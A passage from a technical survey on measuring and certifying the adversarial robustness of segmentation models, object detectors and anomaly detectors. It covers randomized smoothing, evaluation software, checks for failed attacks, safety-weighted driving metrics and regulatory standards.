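| Pascal Context | Quarter | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 10 | 0 | 61 | 33 |

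The ordinary network at full scale has an accuracy of 97% and an mIoU of 81% on Cityscapes, and 77% and 42% on Pascal Context. Much of the loss comes from training on noisy images, which alone reduces mIoU on Cityscapes to 57%. Certification then raises it to 59%. Abstaining on a mislabelled pixel removes a false positive from the wrong class, so a high abstention rate can make mIoU look better. Testers should always report mIoU and the abstention rate together.

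The guarantee is also somewhat narrower than Fischer and colleagues state. They write that the output for a certified pixel can't change within the radius, and *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) repeats this. The proof shows only that the most common label stays the same. Its share can fall from 75% to 50% at the edge of the radius, so the model may label a pixel in the original image but abstain on it in the attacked one.

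The mIoU in the table isn't a floor either, because an attack can give the abstained pixels any label. Suppose a class has 100 pixels, 80 of them certified, and the model abstains on 30 pixels of other classes. The reported IoU is 80/100, or 0.80. If an attack gives all 30 the label of the first class, the IoU falls to 80/130, or 0.62. A tester can compute a true floor by assuming that every abstained pixel gets the worst possible label. Pixel accuracy doesn't have this problem if the attacked system always returns the most common label, because abstained pixels already count as wrong.

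Later work tries to reduce abstentions. The hierarchical method gives an unstable pixel a coarser label where possible, such as "vehicle" instead of "car". *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) combines smoothing with diffusion models, which can remove noise from the copies before the network labels them.

### Certified anomaly scores

For an anomaly detector, smoothing can bound the score. The tester replaces each anomalous image's median score with its guaranteed minimum and each normal image's with its guaranteed maximum. The AUROC computed from these scores is a lower bound on the smoothed detector's AUROC under any attack the guarantee covers, for the same reason that a tester can choose the worst attack for each image separately.

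Cao and colleagues apply smoothing to their detector AdvRAD and compute a certified AUROC in a similar way. For every alarm threshold, they count the anomalies certain to stay above it and the normal images certain to stay below it. The table shows the results, in per cent, for four MVTec AD categories at different ℓ2 radii. At a radius of 0, the smoothed detector faces no attack.

| Category | σ = 0.125, radius 0 | σ = 0.125, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.2 |
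|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 99.9 | 92.0 | 66.5 | 28.8 | 12.4 |
| Grid | 100 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Toothbrush | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 98.1 | 91.7 |
| Wood | 98.3 | 84.8 | 96.0 | 79.2 | 66.7 |

More noise allows a larger certified radius but can also hide the defect. For bottles, doubling the noise level σ lowers AUROC from 99.9% to 66.5% even without an attack. Cao and colleagues call this a major limitation of smoothing for anomaly detection, and it makes the method least suitable for faint defects.

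With σ = 0.125, certified AUROC at a radius of 0.2 is 0% in all four categories. This is probably due more to the small number of noisy copies than to any weakness in the detector. Certifying that radius requires a vote share of at least Φ(1.6), or 94.5%. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 93.3% on that share at 99.9% confidence. More copies might have produced useful lower bounds on AUROC in some categories.

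The theorem by Cao and colleagues also needs a correction, because they conclude that the average of the noisy scores is above the threshold whenever most of the scores are. If 60% of the noisy copies score 0.6 and the rest score 0, most scores are above a threshold of 0.5, but the average is only 0.36. The median is 0.6, so the guarantee holds if the detector uses the median. A detector that uses the average needs a different kind of bound. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), for example, gives bounds on a classifier's expected confidence score.

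*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) extended randomized smoothing to anomaly detection in time series, such as a machine's sensor readings. It measures the size of a change by dynamic time warping, a distance that allows parts of a series to stretch or shrink. This distance suits signals that run slightly fast or slow, but the guarantee doesn't cover images.

### How small the certified changes are

As Winter and colleagues note, attacks on detectors most often use an ℓ∞ budget, whereas Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball. The difference is enormous for large images. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of

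(8/255) · √786,432 ≈ 27.8

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the certified radius is 0.17. This is about 165 times smaller than the length (L2 norm) of a change of 8/255 to every value in an image with 786,432 colour values. A change of length 0.17 could alter every value by a twentieth of a level, or 28 values by 8 levels each. For a full-size Cityscapes image, the length of an 8/255 change is about 79.

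More noise can't close this gap. With the same vote threshold, a radius of 27.8 would require a σ of about 41, which is 41 times the range from black to white. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes and several negative results that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

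A certified score at radius 0.17 and an attacked score at 8/255 therefore don't bound the same worst case. To bound it from both sides, a tester has to attack the smoothed model within the certified ℓ2 ball, as Chiang and colleagues did. Patch certificates allow far larger changes in one place. A patch covering 1% of a 512 × 512 image can change it by an ℓ2 distance of up to about 89, but ObjectSeeker gives no guarantee if every pixel outside the patch changes by a single intensity level.

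### The smoothed model and the deployed one

A smoothing certificate applies only to the vote over noisy copies of an image, not to a single run of the underlying network, even on the clean image. The network might label 98 of 100 noisy copies correctly and the original wrongly. If a developer certifies the smoothed version but installs the ordinary network because it is faster and more accurate, the certificate doesn't cover the installed network.

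Using the smoothed model takes a lot of computation. Chiang and colleagues ran the detector 2,000 times per image. Fischer and colleagues needed 93 seconds on one graphics card to label a Cityscapes image, which the ordinary network labels in half a second. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies this heavy computation as the method's main weakness in practice. Using fewer copies would save time but make the vote less reliable. Near the edge of the certified radius, the correct label may get barely more than half the votes, in which case a vote over ten copies would often be wrong.

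Patch certificates and interval bounds are easier to carry over to a real system. ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds as long as the system runs all the masks, and Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics cards and further optimisation reduce the delay to 40 milliseconds per VOC image. An interval bound applies to the network itself, so the developer can install that network unchanged, but so far this works only for networks as simple as the one for runways.

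## What evaluation software has to do differently

For large models, certificates cover only patches or very small changes, so most worst-case scores come from attacks. Because few testers write these attacks themselves, their results also depend on their software, and most established tools come from work on image classifiers.

### Tools built around one label

Foolbox and Torchattacks, two widely used attack libraries, require a model that returns one row of logits for each image. The tester supplies the images and one correct label for each. The library computes the loss, runs the search and returns the altered images. An attack succeeds if a wrong class has the highest logit. The same interface is enough for RobustBench, which only has to count correct answers.

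*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (May 2025) describes both libraries as focused on classification, and neither had changed by January 2026. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined the public code of 28 tools on 21 January. Foolbox had last changed in 2024, and Torchattacks and AutoAttack in 2023. Only five of the 28 tools had changed in the previous 180 days. The study doesn't cover RobustBench.

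Old code can still work well, and a fixed test such as AutoAttack doesn't need frequent changes. But an unmaintained library may stop working with newer versions of the software it depends on, and nobody is likely to add support for bounding boxes or label maps. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that safety documentation record a tool's name, exact version and software environment.

An attack library written for classifiers may run on a segmentation model without an error, because common implementations of cross-entropy also accept a map of labels. PGD then maximises the average loss over all pixels, which is one of the weakest objectives for attacking segmentation models, so the robustness score looks plausible but is far too high.

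### New tools in 2026

Most libraries require the tester to install the model in the library's own software environment, which often causes conflicts. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model in its existing environment. The tool, published in October, tests LiDAR segmentation models and detectors through three kinds of request. These return a description of the model, its predictions, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Black-box attacks don't use the gradient request.

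Whoever connects a model to LiDAR-SHIELD also supplies the loss, so each task can have its own. However, the attack then receives the gradient of that one loss. To compare several segmentation losses, or to run separate attacks for missed and invented objects, a tester would have to change the model's side of the connection each time. A more flexible tool would request the model's raw outputs z, compute any loss L from them, and send ∂L/∂z back to the model, which would return

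∂L/∂x = (∂z/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z

The same connection would then work for every loss. For a segmentation model, z would be the logits of every pixel, and for a detector it would be all candidate boxes before thresholding and NMS.

*VCR-Bench* (2026), also from October, is a benchmark that combines video classifiers, attacks and defences in one test procedure. A third tool, SemProbe, lets a user mark part of a photograph and describe what should appear there. An image generator makes the change, and the tool shows how an object detector responds. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (2026) demonstrates it on a detector for hands on a saw table. The user chooses every change, so SemProbe can find individual failures but doesn't give a worst-case score.

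### What the software has to record

AutoAttack needs to store only whether each image is broken. For segmentation, the software has to store the true positives, false positives and false negatives of every class, separately for each image and attack. For detection, it has to store each box's class, confidence, size and correctness at every IoU threshold, along with the number of real objects. For anomaly detection, it has to store the scores. A tester can then repeat the greedy selection when a new attack appears without rerunning the old ones, which wouldn't be possible with only an mIoU for the whole test set.

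These records take up little space. With 151 classes, 2,000 images and three attacks, a segmentation test produces about 2.7 million counts, or 11 megabytes at four bytes each. The altered images would take up 4.7 gigabytes at 512 × 512 pixels and one byte per colour value.

The software should also keep the most damaging image found during a run, since the last one may be less damaging. In segmentation, which image is most damaging depends on the score used. For example, step 180 might leave the fewest correct pixels and step 240 the lowest class-balanced accuracy, so the software should save the counts from both steps.

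The perturbation budget should apply to the input as it enters the real system, because resizing can remove much of a perturbation's effect, as it did with AFOG. LiDAR-SHIELD's segmentation attacks instead change the flat image that the software makes from the point cloud, and some of the altered images may not correspond to any possible laser scan. Its attacks on detectors move, add or remove the points themselves, which is closer to what a sensor could record.

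Mixing up units can also ruin a test. SemSegBench and DetecBench come from the same developers, and the usage examples for both set the budget to 8, meaning 8/255. The step size is 0.01 in the SemSegBench example and 2.55 in the DetecBench example, which is the same step because 0.01 · 255 = 2.55. If a tester copied 0.01 into DetecBench, 20 steps would move each colour value by at most 0.2 levels from its starting point, and the detector would look much more robust than it is.

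For detectors, the software has to report how it handles NMS and other post-processing. In the earlier shifted-box example, the attack removed the good box only because the NMS threshold was 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, NMS would keep both boxes and the detector would still find the car. The tester should therefore compute the loss on the candidate boxes but measure the score with the deployed system's settings, and publish those settings.

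Finally, the tool must support adaptive attacks. *VCR-Bench* warns that preprocessing, randomness and smoothing over time can cause tests with ordinary attacks to overestimate robustness. A tester must be able to average gradients over several random draws, include the defence's preprocessing in the gradient, and supply a substitute gradient for any step that has none. The last two are impossible if the software gives no access to the steps inside the model and its defence.

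### SemSegBench and DetecBench

SemSegBench and DetecBench are the largest attempt so far to provide such software for segmentation and detection. They build on mmsegmentation and MMDetection, two popular collections of models. They report 2,052 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 4,087 evaluations of 61 detectors. If a user requests an evaluation that already exists, the software returns the stored result.

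The developers summarise the attacks in a Reliability Measure:

ReM = min over attacks a of S(a)

where S(a) is the mIoU or mAP on the whole test set under attack a. For segmentation, the attacks are PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. For detection, they are PGD and BIM, which is PGD without the random start. Each attack runs for 20 steps. The measure keeps the best single attack for the whole test set, so a greedy choice for each image could produce a lower score from the same runs.

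Because nearly all the segmentation models fail completely at 8/255, their ranking at this budget has little practical meaning. A tool should therefore test several budgets, including very small ones. For example, the TsallisPGD attack left a robust Cityscapes model with a pixel accuracy of 62.9% at 0.25/255 and 4.1% at 1/255.

The developers also used an ℓ2 budget, under which segmentation models with a higher clean mIoU were clearly more robust. They conclude that the models are slightly more robust to ℓ2 attacks, but this is probably because the ℓ2 budget allowed a much smaller change. They give that budget as 64, which probably means 64/255, or 0.25. In a 512 × 512 pixel image, a change of 8/255 to every colour value has an ℓ2 length about 110 times as large.

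Detectors with a higher clean mAP also did better on corrupted images. For attacks, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* first reports a weak positive correlation between clean mAP and reliability, but later concludes that there is none. It also finds no correlation between performance under attack and under corruption. However, a few corruptions, such as simulated motion blur and fog, made nearly every detector's worst score very low, which could hide a relationship.

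DetecBench records mAP separately for small, medium and large objects, but its developers analyse only the overall mAP because all four scores rise and fall together across models. They checked this on clean images and under two types of corruption, but not under attack. A strong correlation also doesn't show that small objects are as safe as large ones, because models could rank the same on both even if every model lost twice as large a share of its score on the small ones.

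### Can a weak attack still rank models?

The developers say they use short, general-purpose attacks because they want to compare models, not measure absolute performance. They argue that 20 steps are enough for this, and report that detectors' scores levelled off after 10. They used only BIM and PGD on detectors because attacks designed for one architecture may need changes before they work on another. They acknowledge that general attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection.

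This defence requires the attacks to overestimate every model's score by about the same amount, and the developers' own results include a counterexample. Mask2Former, a transformer for segmentation, doesn't provide a separate loss for each pixel in its current implementation, so they could attack it only with PGD. After 20 steps, it looked slightly more robust than other models. They then ran PGD for 40 steps at 2/255 on Mask2Former and SegFormer. Mask2Former's mIoU fell to 0.35%, while SegFormer's was 3.8%. The second test changed both the budget and the number of steps, so it doesn't show which change reversed the order. The developers conclude that Mask2Former is merely harder to attack, but their main text still uses its apparent robustness as evidence that larger models aren't always more reliable.

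Weak attacks are even riskier when comparing defended models. The study's appendix lists published results in which DDC-AT has an mIoU of 23.0% after ten steps of CosPGD at 8/255, compared with 17.1% for standard adversarial training. Halmosi and colleagues had already reduced the mIoU of DDC-AT models to nearly zero with stronger attacks, so DDC-AT's six-point lead is probably an artefact of the short attack.

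For detectors, the choice of loss is the bigger problem. BIM and PGD maximise the same loss and differ only in their starting point, so using both adds little variety. Once the score levels off, more steps of the same attack would achieve little, but an attack with a different loss might still do much more damage, as AFOG-V did to DETA.

The 20-step results are still strong evidence that ordinary models fail at 8/255, because a successful attack proves the failure. They are much weaker evidence of how the models that keep a substantial score rank against each other.

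### The cost of a stronger test

A stronger test takes far more computation. The validation set of ADE20K has 2,000 images. Running three attacks of 300 steps on each, as SEA does, takes

3 · 300 · 2,000 = 1,800,000

gradient steps. One attack of 20 steps takes 40,000, or a forty-fifth as many. If each step takes a tenth of a second on one graphics card, the full test takes 50 hours per model and the short one 67 minutes. For ten models, that is three weeks compared with 11 hours, and testing at several budgets multiplies both figures.

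A tester can avoid much of this computation by running the short attack first. If it brings mIoU down to 0.3%, a longer attack can lower the score by at most 0.3 points more. Starting with the smallest budget saves even more, because a model that fails at that budget also fails at every larger one. Only models that keep a substantial score need the full ensemble.

### Comparing attack implementations

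Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. It ran them on nine image classifiers with a limit of 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. A limit on steps would have been unfair because some attacks need several passes per step.

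AttackBench wraps the model in software that counts the passes and saves the best altered image. When an attack reaches the pass limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack cannot progress further. The attack's code does not need to change.

For each attack, AttackBench plots the classifier's accuracy against the perturbation budget. It also builds a curve for the best known result by taking, for every image, the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack. An attack's optimality on one model is

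( ρ · ε₀ − A ) / ( ρ · ε₀ − A* )

where ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best curve up to ε₀. If clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 levels, ρ · ε₀ is 9. An attack with an area of 4 then has an optimality of (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83%, if the best area is 3. AttackBench averages this over models to rank the attacks.

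The table gives CIFAR-10 results as percentages. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another large library. BB is an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation.

| Attack | Norm | Implementation | Success with no budget limit | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | ℓ1 | Original | 100 | 90.9 |
| Auto-PGD | ℓ1 | ART | 98.8 | 25.6 |
| Auto-PGD | ℓ∞ | Original | 100 | 97.5 |
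| Auto-PGD | ℓ∞ | ART | 94.5 | 77.5 |
| BB | ℓ∞ | Foolbox | 42.9 | 32.0 |

Cinà and colleagues trace ART's low ℓ1 score to a default setting. ART starts Auto-PGD from five random points, while the original code starts from one, so ART uses up its passes before it can try smaller budgets. The low score doesn't prove that ART's code is wrong, and ART might do much better with more passes. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code had an optimality of only 39.1%, compared with 97.0% for the version in the AdvLib library. The original used the cross-entropy loss, and AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio loss.

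The comparison also revealed programming errors that made some attacks crash. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise testers to audit an attack's implementation before using it to evaluate a model.

AttackBench covers only classifiers, for which each image has a smallest perturbation that changes the label. A version for segmentation would need another definition of success, such as ALMA prox's requirement that 99% of the pixels be wrong. It could instead plot mIoU against the budget, but building the best known curve would then require a greedy selection at every budget.

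### Checking for a failed attack

The software can run several checks automatically and warn the tester when an attack has probably failed.

| Check | What a sound attack should show | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| More steps and other step sizes | The score hardly changes | The score keeps falling |
| Several random restarts | Restarts give similar scores | One restart does far more damage than the rest |
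| Larger budgets, up to no limit | The score never rises and ends near zero | The score rises or levels off well above zero |
| Transfer from another model, or a black-box attack | The white-box attack does more damage | The white-box attack does less damage |

LiDAR-SHIELD's results show two of these warning signs. Gkillas and colleagues attacked LENet, a LiDAR segmentation model with a clean mIoU of 64.7% on the road-scene dataset SemanticKITTI. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, 40 steps of PGD reduced mIoU to 38.3%, but Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients, reduced it to 19.5%. Even when PGD had a budget of 0.5, mIoU was still 34.7%. Square Attack found much worse inputs than PGD, although the paper describes white-box attacks like PGD as giving an upper bound on the risk.

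The step size may explain the gap. Each PGD step was one fortieth of the budget, so in 40 steps a value could reach the edge of the allowed range only if its gradient never changed sign. A value that moved up 30 times and down 10 times would end up only halfway to the edge. Masked gradients or a poor choice of loss could also explain the gap. Rerunning PGD with larger steps would be an easy first check.

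The other warning sign comes from SECOND, a LiDAR detector. It kept 65.3% of its mAP on the KITTI dataset when the attack could move the points it added by up to 0.5 metres, but 71.1% when the limit was 0.7 metres. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that under the larger limit the attack moved points away from the most influential places. But the larger limit also allows every placement that the smaller one does, so the higher score means that the search missed a stronger attack.

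An attack can pass one of these checks and still be weak. Testing with an unlimited budget shows that Foolbox's version of BB is weak, since it succeeded on only 42.9% of images. The same test would give little reason to suspect ART's ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD, which succeeded on 98.8% but usually needed much larger changes than the best attacks did.

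## What a worst-case score can tell a safety decision

A well-designed attack shows how badly a model's output can fail, but a safety decision depends on whether that failure could hurt someone. The same drop in recall can be harmless or fatal, depending on which object the detector misses, how near the object is and how many frames the miss lasts.

### From a missed pedestrian to a collision

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 16.1 metres to stop. That leaves 13.9 metres, or one second, before it has to start braking. A camera that takes 20 frames a second gives the detector about 20 chances to find the pedestrian. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 18 frames but succeeds in the 19th, and the car reacts at once, the car still stops in time. If the detector misses the pedestrian in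 all 20, the car can't stop in time. The average miss rate is therefore less informative than the longest run of missed frames before the last moment to brake.

Most driving systems also have a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames and passes a list of objects to the planner. The tracker in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) accepts an object after one detection and deletes it if it goes undetected for one second. This compensates for many missed detections, but a single false box can leave a phantom obstacle on the list for a second. A tracker that waits for several detections before accepting an object ignores more phantoms but reacts later to real pedestrians.

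A second sensor can also help. LiDAR may detect a pedestrian that the camera missed, although it can't read a stop sign. If each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.01% of the time. Heavy fog or an attack on both sensors would break that independence.

Factory inspection offers fewer chances to correct a missed defect. If a brake disc passes or fails based on a single photograph, a disc with a missed crack leaves the factory unless someone checks it again.

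### Attacks on whole driving systems

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs make a car run the sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often four detectors missed them in each distance range. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and randomly deleted detections of the sign at those rates.

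The five combinations of attack and detector had success rates of 5.2% to 71.2%, averaged over distance, but the car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. At 30 mph it needs about 15 metres to brake. In one case, YOLOv3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. At 20 frames a second, the car covers those 5 metres in about seven frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the sign in all seven is less than one in ten million.

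The highest success rate also overstates what the attack did. The table gives the percentage of frames in which YOLOv2 found the sign.

| Distance in metres | 4–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 100 | 100 | 71.3 | 31.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered sign | 58.2 | 90.0 | 76.2 | 34.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column combines four 5-metre ranges. Averaged over all nine ranges, the miss rate is the published 71.2% for the altered sign, but it is 66.4% for the ordinary sign. Most of the altered sign's misses come from distances at which YOLOv2 can't find any stop sign. Testers should always report the miss rate without an attack too.

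The simulation may also be too optimistic, because it deletes each detection independently. A real patch looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses the sign once will probably miss it again. More importantly, the attacks were not designed to defeat the whole system. Wang and colleagues then built an attack that accounts for the sign's size at each distance and the car's braking distance. It raised the violation rate by around 70%, which must mean percentage points because the rate started at zero. The earlier zeros were therefore not worst-case results, just as a transfer attack's score is not.

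Small errors can cause accidents too. *EMPERROR* (2024) uses a generative model of a detector's typical errors and searches it for errors that make a planned path collide with another object within three seconds. The errors in successful attacks were similar to those of an ordinary detector, or smaller. A planner can therefore fail even when its detector would score well, depending on which object the errors affect and when.

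In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four driving planners on one recorded drive. A patch with a random texture did not change the collision rates, but its attack success rate against one planner was also 100%. As with the stop signs, a success rate can include outcomes unrelated to harm.

Human drivers can also stop an attack from leading to a hazard. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that attacks on steering remained hard to counter, though very alert drivers prevented more of the hazards.

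Open-loop testing, which uses recorded drives, can't show most of these recoveries because the recorded images don't change when the car brakes or swerves. In closed-loop testing, each decision affects what the simulated sensors record next. *AD²* (2026) calls open-loop tests insufficient and compares driving systems in a closed loop with and without an attack.

The choice of score matters because an attack can improve one score while worsening another. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) defines the collision rate as the share of scenarios with a planned path in which that path leads to a collision. The safe driving rate is the share of all scenarios with a collision-free path. If the planner finds a path in 80 of 100 scenarios and 8 of these paths lead to a collision, the collision rate is 10% and the safe driving rate is 72%. If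 an attack leaves only 40 paths, with 2 collisions, the collision rate improves to 5% but the safe driving rate falls to 38%. Testers should report both, especially since a car without a path may simply stop.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Closed-loop tests take a lot of work, so some researchers instead weight a detector's errors by how dangerous they are. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives each object B three scores between 0 and 1. They depend on its distance from the car, how close to the car their paths may cross, and how soon it could reach that point. The distance score follows a parabola that falls slowly near the car and faster further away:

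κ_d(B) = 1 − (d / D_max)²

where d is the distance and D_max the distance at which the score reaches zero. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes how a weighted sum of the three scores gives the object's overall weight κ(B), which then enters a safety-weighted recall:

R_S = Σ κ(B) over objects found / Σ κ(B) over all objects

Suppose pedestrians stand 5, 40 and 45 metres away, D_max is 50 metres and the weights depend only on distance. The weights are then 0.99, 0.36 and 0.19. If the detector misses one pedestrian, ordinary recall is 2/3 regardless of which one. Weighted recall is 0.88 if it misses the farthest pedestrian and 0.36 if it misses the nearest.

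This score also suits worst-case tests because its weights depend on the real objects, not on the attack. The tester can therefore choose the worst attack for each image separately, as with ordinary recall. An attack could also multiply each object's loss by κ(B) to focus on the nearest people.

*EPSM* (2025) combines how necessary it is to detect an object with how severe a collision with it would be. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that measures based on distance directly give a threshold for calling an object critical. A tester can then count the critical objects that the detector missed. That is often more useful than a weighted average, because thousands of easy detections can hide one missed child in front of the car.

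### The objection that optimised noise is unrealistic

The main objection to worst-case scores, that optimised pixel noise doesn't occur by chance, is largely correct. Xie and colleagues found that shuffling the values of their perturbations removed nearly all the damage to a detector, and the random patch in *Off the Rails* did not increase collisions.

Geometry explains why. Suppose a model's decision changes at a flat boundary, and an image lies at distance m from it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ pushes the image across with probability

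Φ( −m/σ )

For a 512 × 512 colour image and σ = 8/255, the noise has a total length of about 27.8, but its component towards the boundary is typically only about 0.03. An attack can put the whole length in that direction. If the distance to the boundary, m, is 1, an attack needs less than 4% of that length to cross it. The same distance is 32 standard deviations for the noise, so in practice the noise will never cross the boundary.

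Worst-case testing is justified because some people attack systems deliberately, but pixel noise is not always the right test. Anyone who can alter every pixel in a car's camera feed could probably replace the images altogether, so patches and objects placed in the scene are more plausible threats. Pixel noise is more relevant when images arrive as files from outside, such as inspection photographs from a supplier.

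Another reply is that a guarantee for every allowed change also covers accidental ones. That is true, but such a guarantee has to come from a certificate rather than a score under attack.

Many accidental changes also lie outside the allowed set. The examples of noise, motion blur and altered saturation in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) all change some colour value by 240 levels, thirty times the usual budget of 8. Even mild camera noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels has an ℓ2 length of about 7 in a 512 × 512 image, roughly 40 times the radius of 0.17 that smoothing certified for segmentation. The reply is right in principle, but current certificates for large models cover too little to make it useful.

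### Probabilistic robustness

If accidents are the main concern, a tester can measure how often random changes cause a failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of a classifier f on an image x with correct label y as

PR(x, ε) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

where δ comes from a stated random distribution within the budget ε. If one in a thousand random changes fools the model, PR is 0.999, while the worst-case score for the image is 0. For a detector, the event could be that it finds a particular pedestrian.

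Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent random trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the failure rate were 0.1% or more, 3,000 trials would produce at least one failure with a probability of at least about 95%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, the limit is about 3/n after n trials without a failure, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such trials. The 30 runs per stop-sign attack without a violation only limit the violation rate to about 9.5%.

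The limit applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. Testing a model on three thousand noisy copies of one photograph doesn't show how it will perform on a different photograph. Successive video frames also aren't independent trials.

The result also doesn't measure the risk from an adversary, who doesn't choose changes at random. If one change in a billion causes a failure, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an attack can use gradients to find it directly. In the flat-boundary example, even billions of random trials would find no failure, but a tiny optimised change would still cause one.

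*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite number of samples can verify probabilistic robustness exactly, so a practical guarantee about that probability itself holds only with some probability. Statistical bounds can still be good evidence if the tester states the confidence level. The choice of distribution is a bigger weakness, because nobody knows exactly which changes a camera will meet. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown. If the tester allows every distribution over the set of changes, the least favourable one puts all its probability on the most damaging change, and the estimate becomes the worst case again.

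### When failure under attack predicts failure under noise

The formula for the flat boundary suggests that the size of the smallest successful attack matters more than whether an attack succeeds at a fixed budget. Under noise with σ = 8/255, an image at distance 1 from the boundary is safe, while one at distance 0.03 fails about 17% of the time. An attack at 8/255 would succeed on both. A tester who wants to predict accidental failures should look for the smallest damaging change, or measure the failure rate under noise directly.

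Real boundaries curve, so this is only a rough guide. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) examines whether an adversarial example reflects the risk from random changes of the same size or is an atypical event. The analysis uses random noise ranging from noise with no preferred direction to noise concentrated around the adversarial direction. If failures are already common when the noise is only slightly biased towards that direction, the attack reveals a broad weakness. Failures that appear only when the noise is almost identical to the attack are unlikely to occur by chance.

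There is better evidence that training against attacks also helps with random noise. *PRBench* compares 13 training methods on 229 classifiers. Adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, and by more than methods designed for random changes. Those methods had higher accuracy on clean images but lower worst-case robustness. Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attacks. The benchmark doesn't cover object detectors, segmentation models or anomaly detectors, where the relationship could differ.

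### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a driving function works as built but isn't good enough, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard sets no minimum mAP or mIoU under attack. It excludes cyberattacks, so a search over realistic weather or lighting fits its purpose much better than optimised pixel noise does.

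ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), covers AI in safety-related vehicle systems. According to its scope, it describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. The scope prescribes no worst-case test or threshold for detection, segmentation or anomaly detection. A developer can use a worst-case score as evidence in the safety argument, but has to explain how the score relates to a vehicle-level hazard.

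### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and allows backup systems for this purpose. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attacks by unauthorised third parties and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. Random and realistic tests are therefore the natural evidence for meeting paragraph 4, while tests using attacks are the natural evidence for meeting paragraph 5.

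Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which attack to run, how large a change to allow or what score is enough. Paragraph 2 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation also changed how the duties apply to some products.

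| System | How Article 15 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Directly, unless equivalent product rules limit it | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, now in Section B | Through new safety requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft, in Section B | Not directly; future vehicle and aviation rules have to take it into account | No single date |

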